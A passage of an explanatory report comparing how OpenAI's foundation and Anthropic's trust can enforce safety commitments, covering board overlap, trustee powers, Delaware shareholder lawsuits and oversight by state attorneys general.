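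Both structures allow the company to put third parties before profit. Anthropic's trust is better insulated from financial pressure, because its share pays nothing. OpenAI reportedly hopes for a valuation of more than $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation $26 billion, slightly more than the $25 billion it has promised for causes such as health. The Foundation's directors could sincerely believe that it would do more good by letting the company grow.

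This conflict is made worse by the overlap between the two boards, since all but two of the Foundation's directors, Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, says that the appointment of Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September only just met the terms of an agreement with California.

Anthropic's trustees have more independence but may find it hard to use. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. They would have to replace directors, who could then dismiss him. If the founders and much of the staff opposed this, the trustees could face the same pressure that OpenAI's board did in 2023. The founders also have a large financial interest. They hold about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them, although they have pledged to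 give away 80 per cent of their equity.

Stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from some normal requirements because the trust controls its board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and governance committee. Anthropic has also set up a board committee on safety and risk, whose two members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

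### Who could enforce the duty

Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* points out that a public benefit corporation's board largely decides how to weigh the interests it must balance. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, people outside the company cannot sue over that balance just because its conduct affects them. Only shareholders can, and they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

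At a valuation of $1 trillion, 2 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $20 billion. Anthropic's flotation has made a lawsuit much easier, because a campaign group that wanted to protect third parties could in principle buy $2 million of shares and sue. It would probably lose unless the directors had been badly informed, had a personal interest in the decision, or had made a decision that no sensible person would approve.

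OpenAI has a public overseer that Anthropic lacks. State attorneys general supervise charities, and California's attorney general used that power to negotiate over OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. His statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), says that he secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety. Anthropic has never been a charity, so he has no similar power over its mission.

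Attorneys general can also investigate either company under ordinary consumer law. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 of them were looking into OpenAI's handling of user safety, data and child protection. These are mostly duties to users. An attorney general could help the people who drink the towns' water only if somebody told the office about the flaw, and that person would most likely work for the developer.
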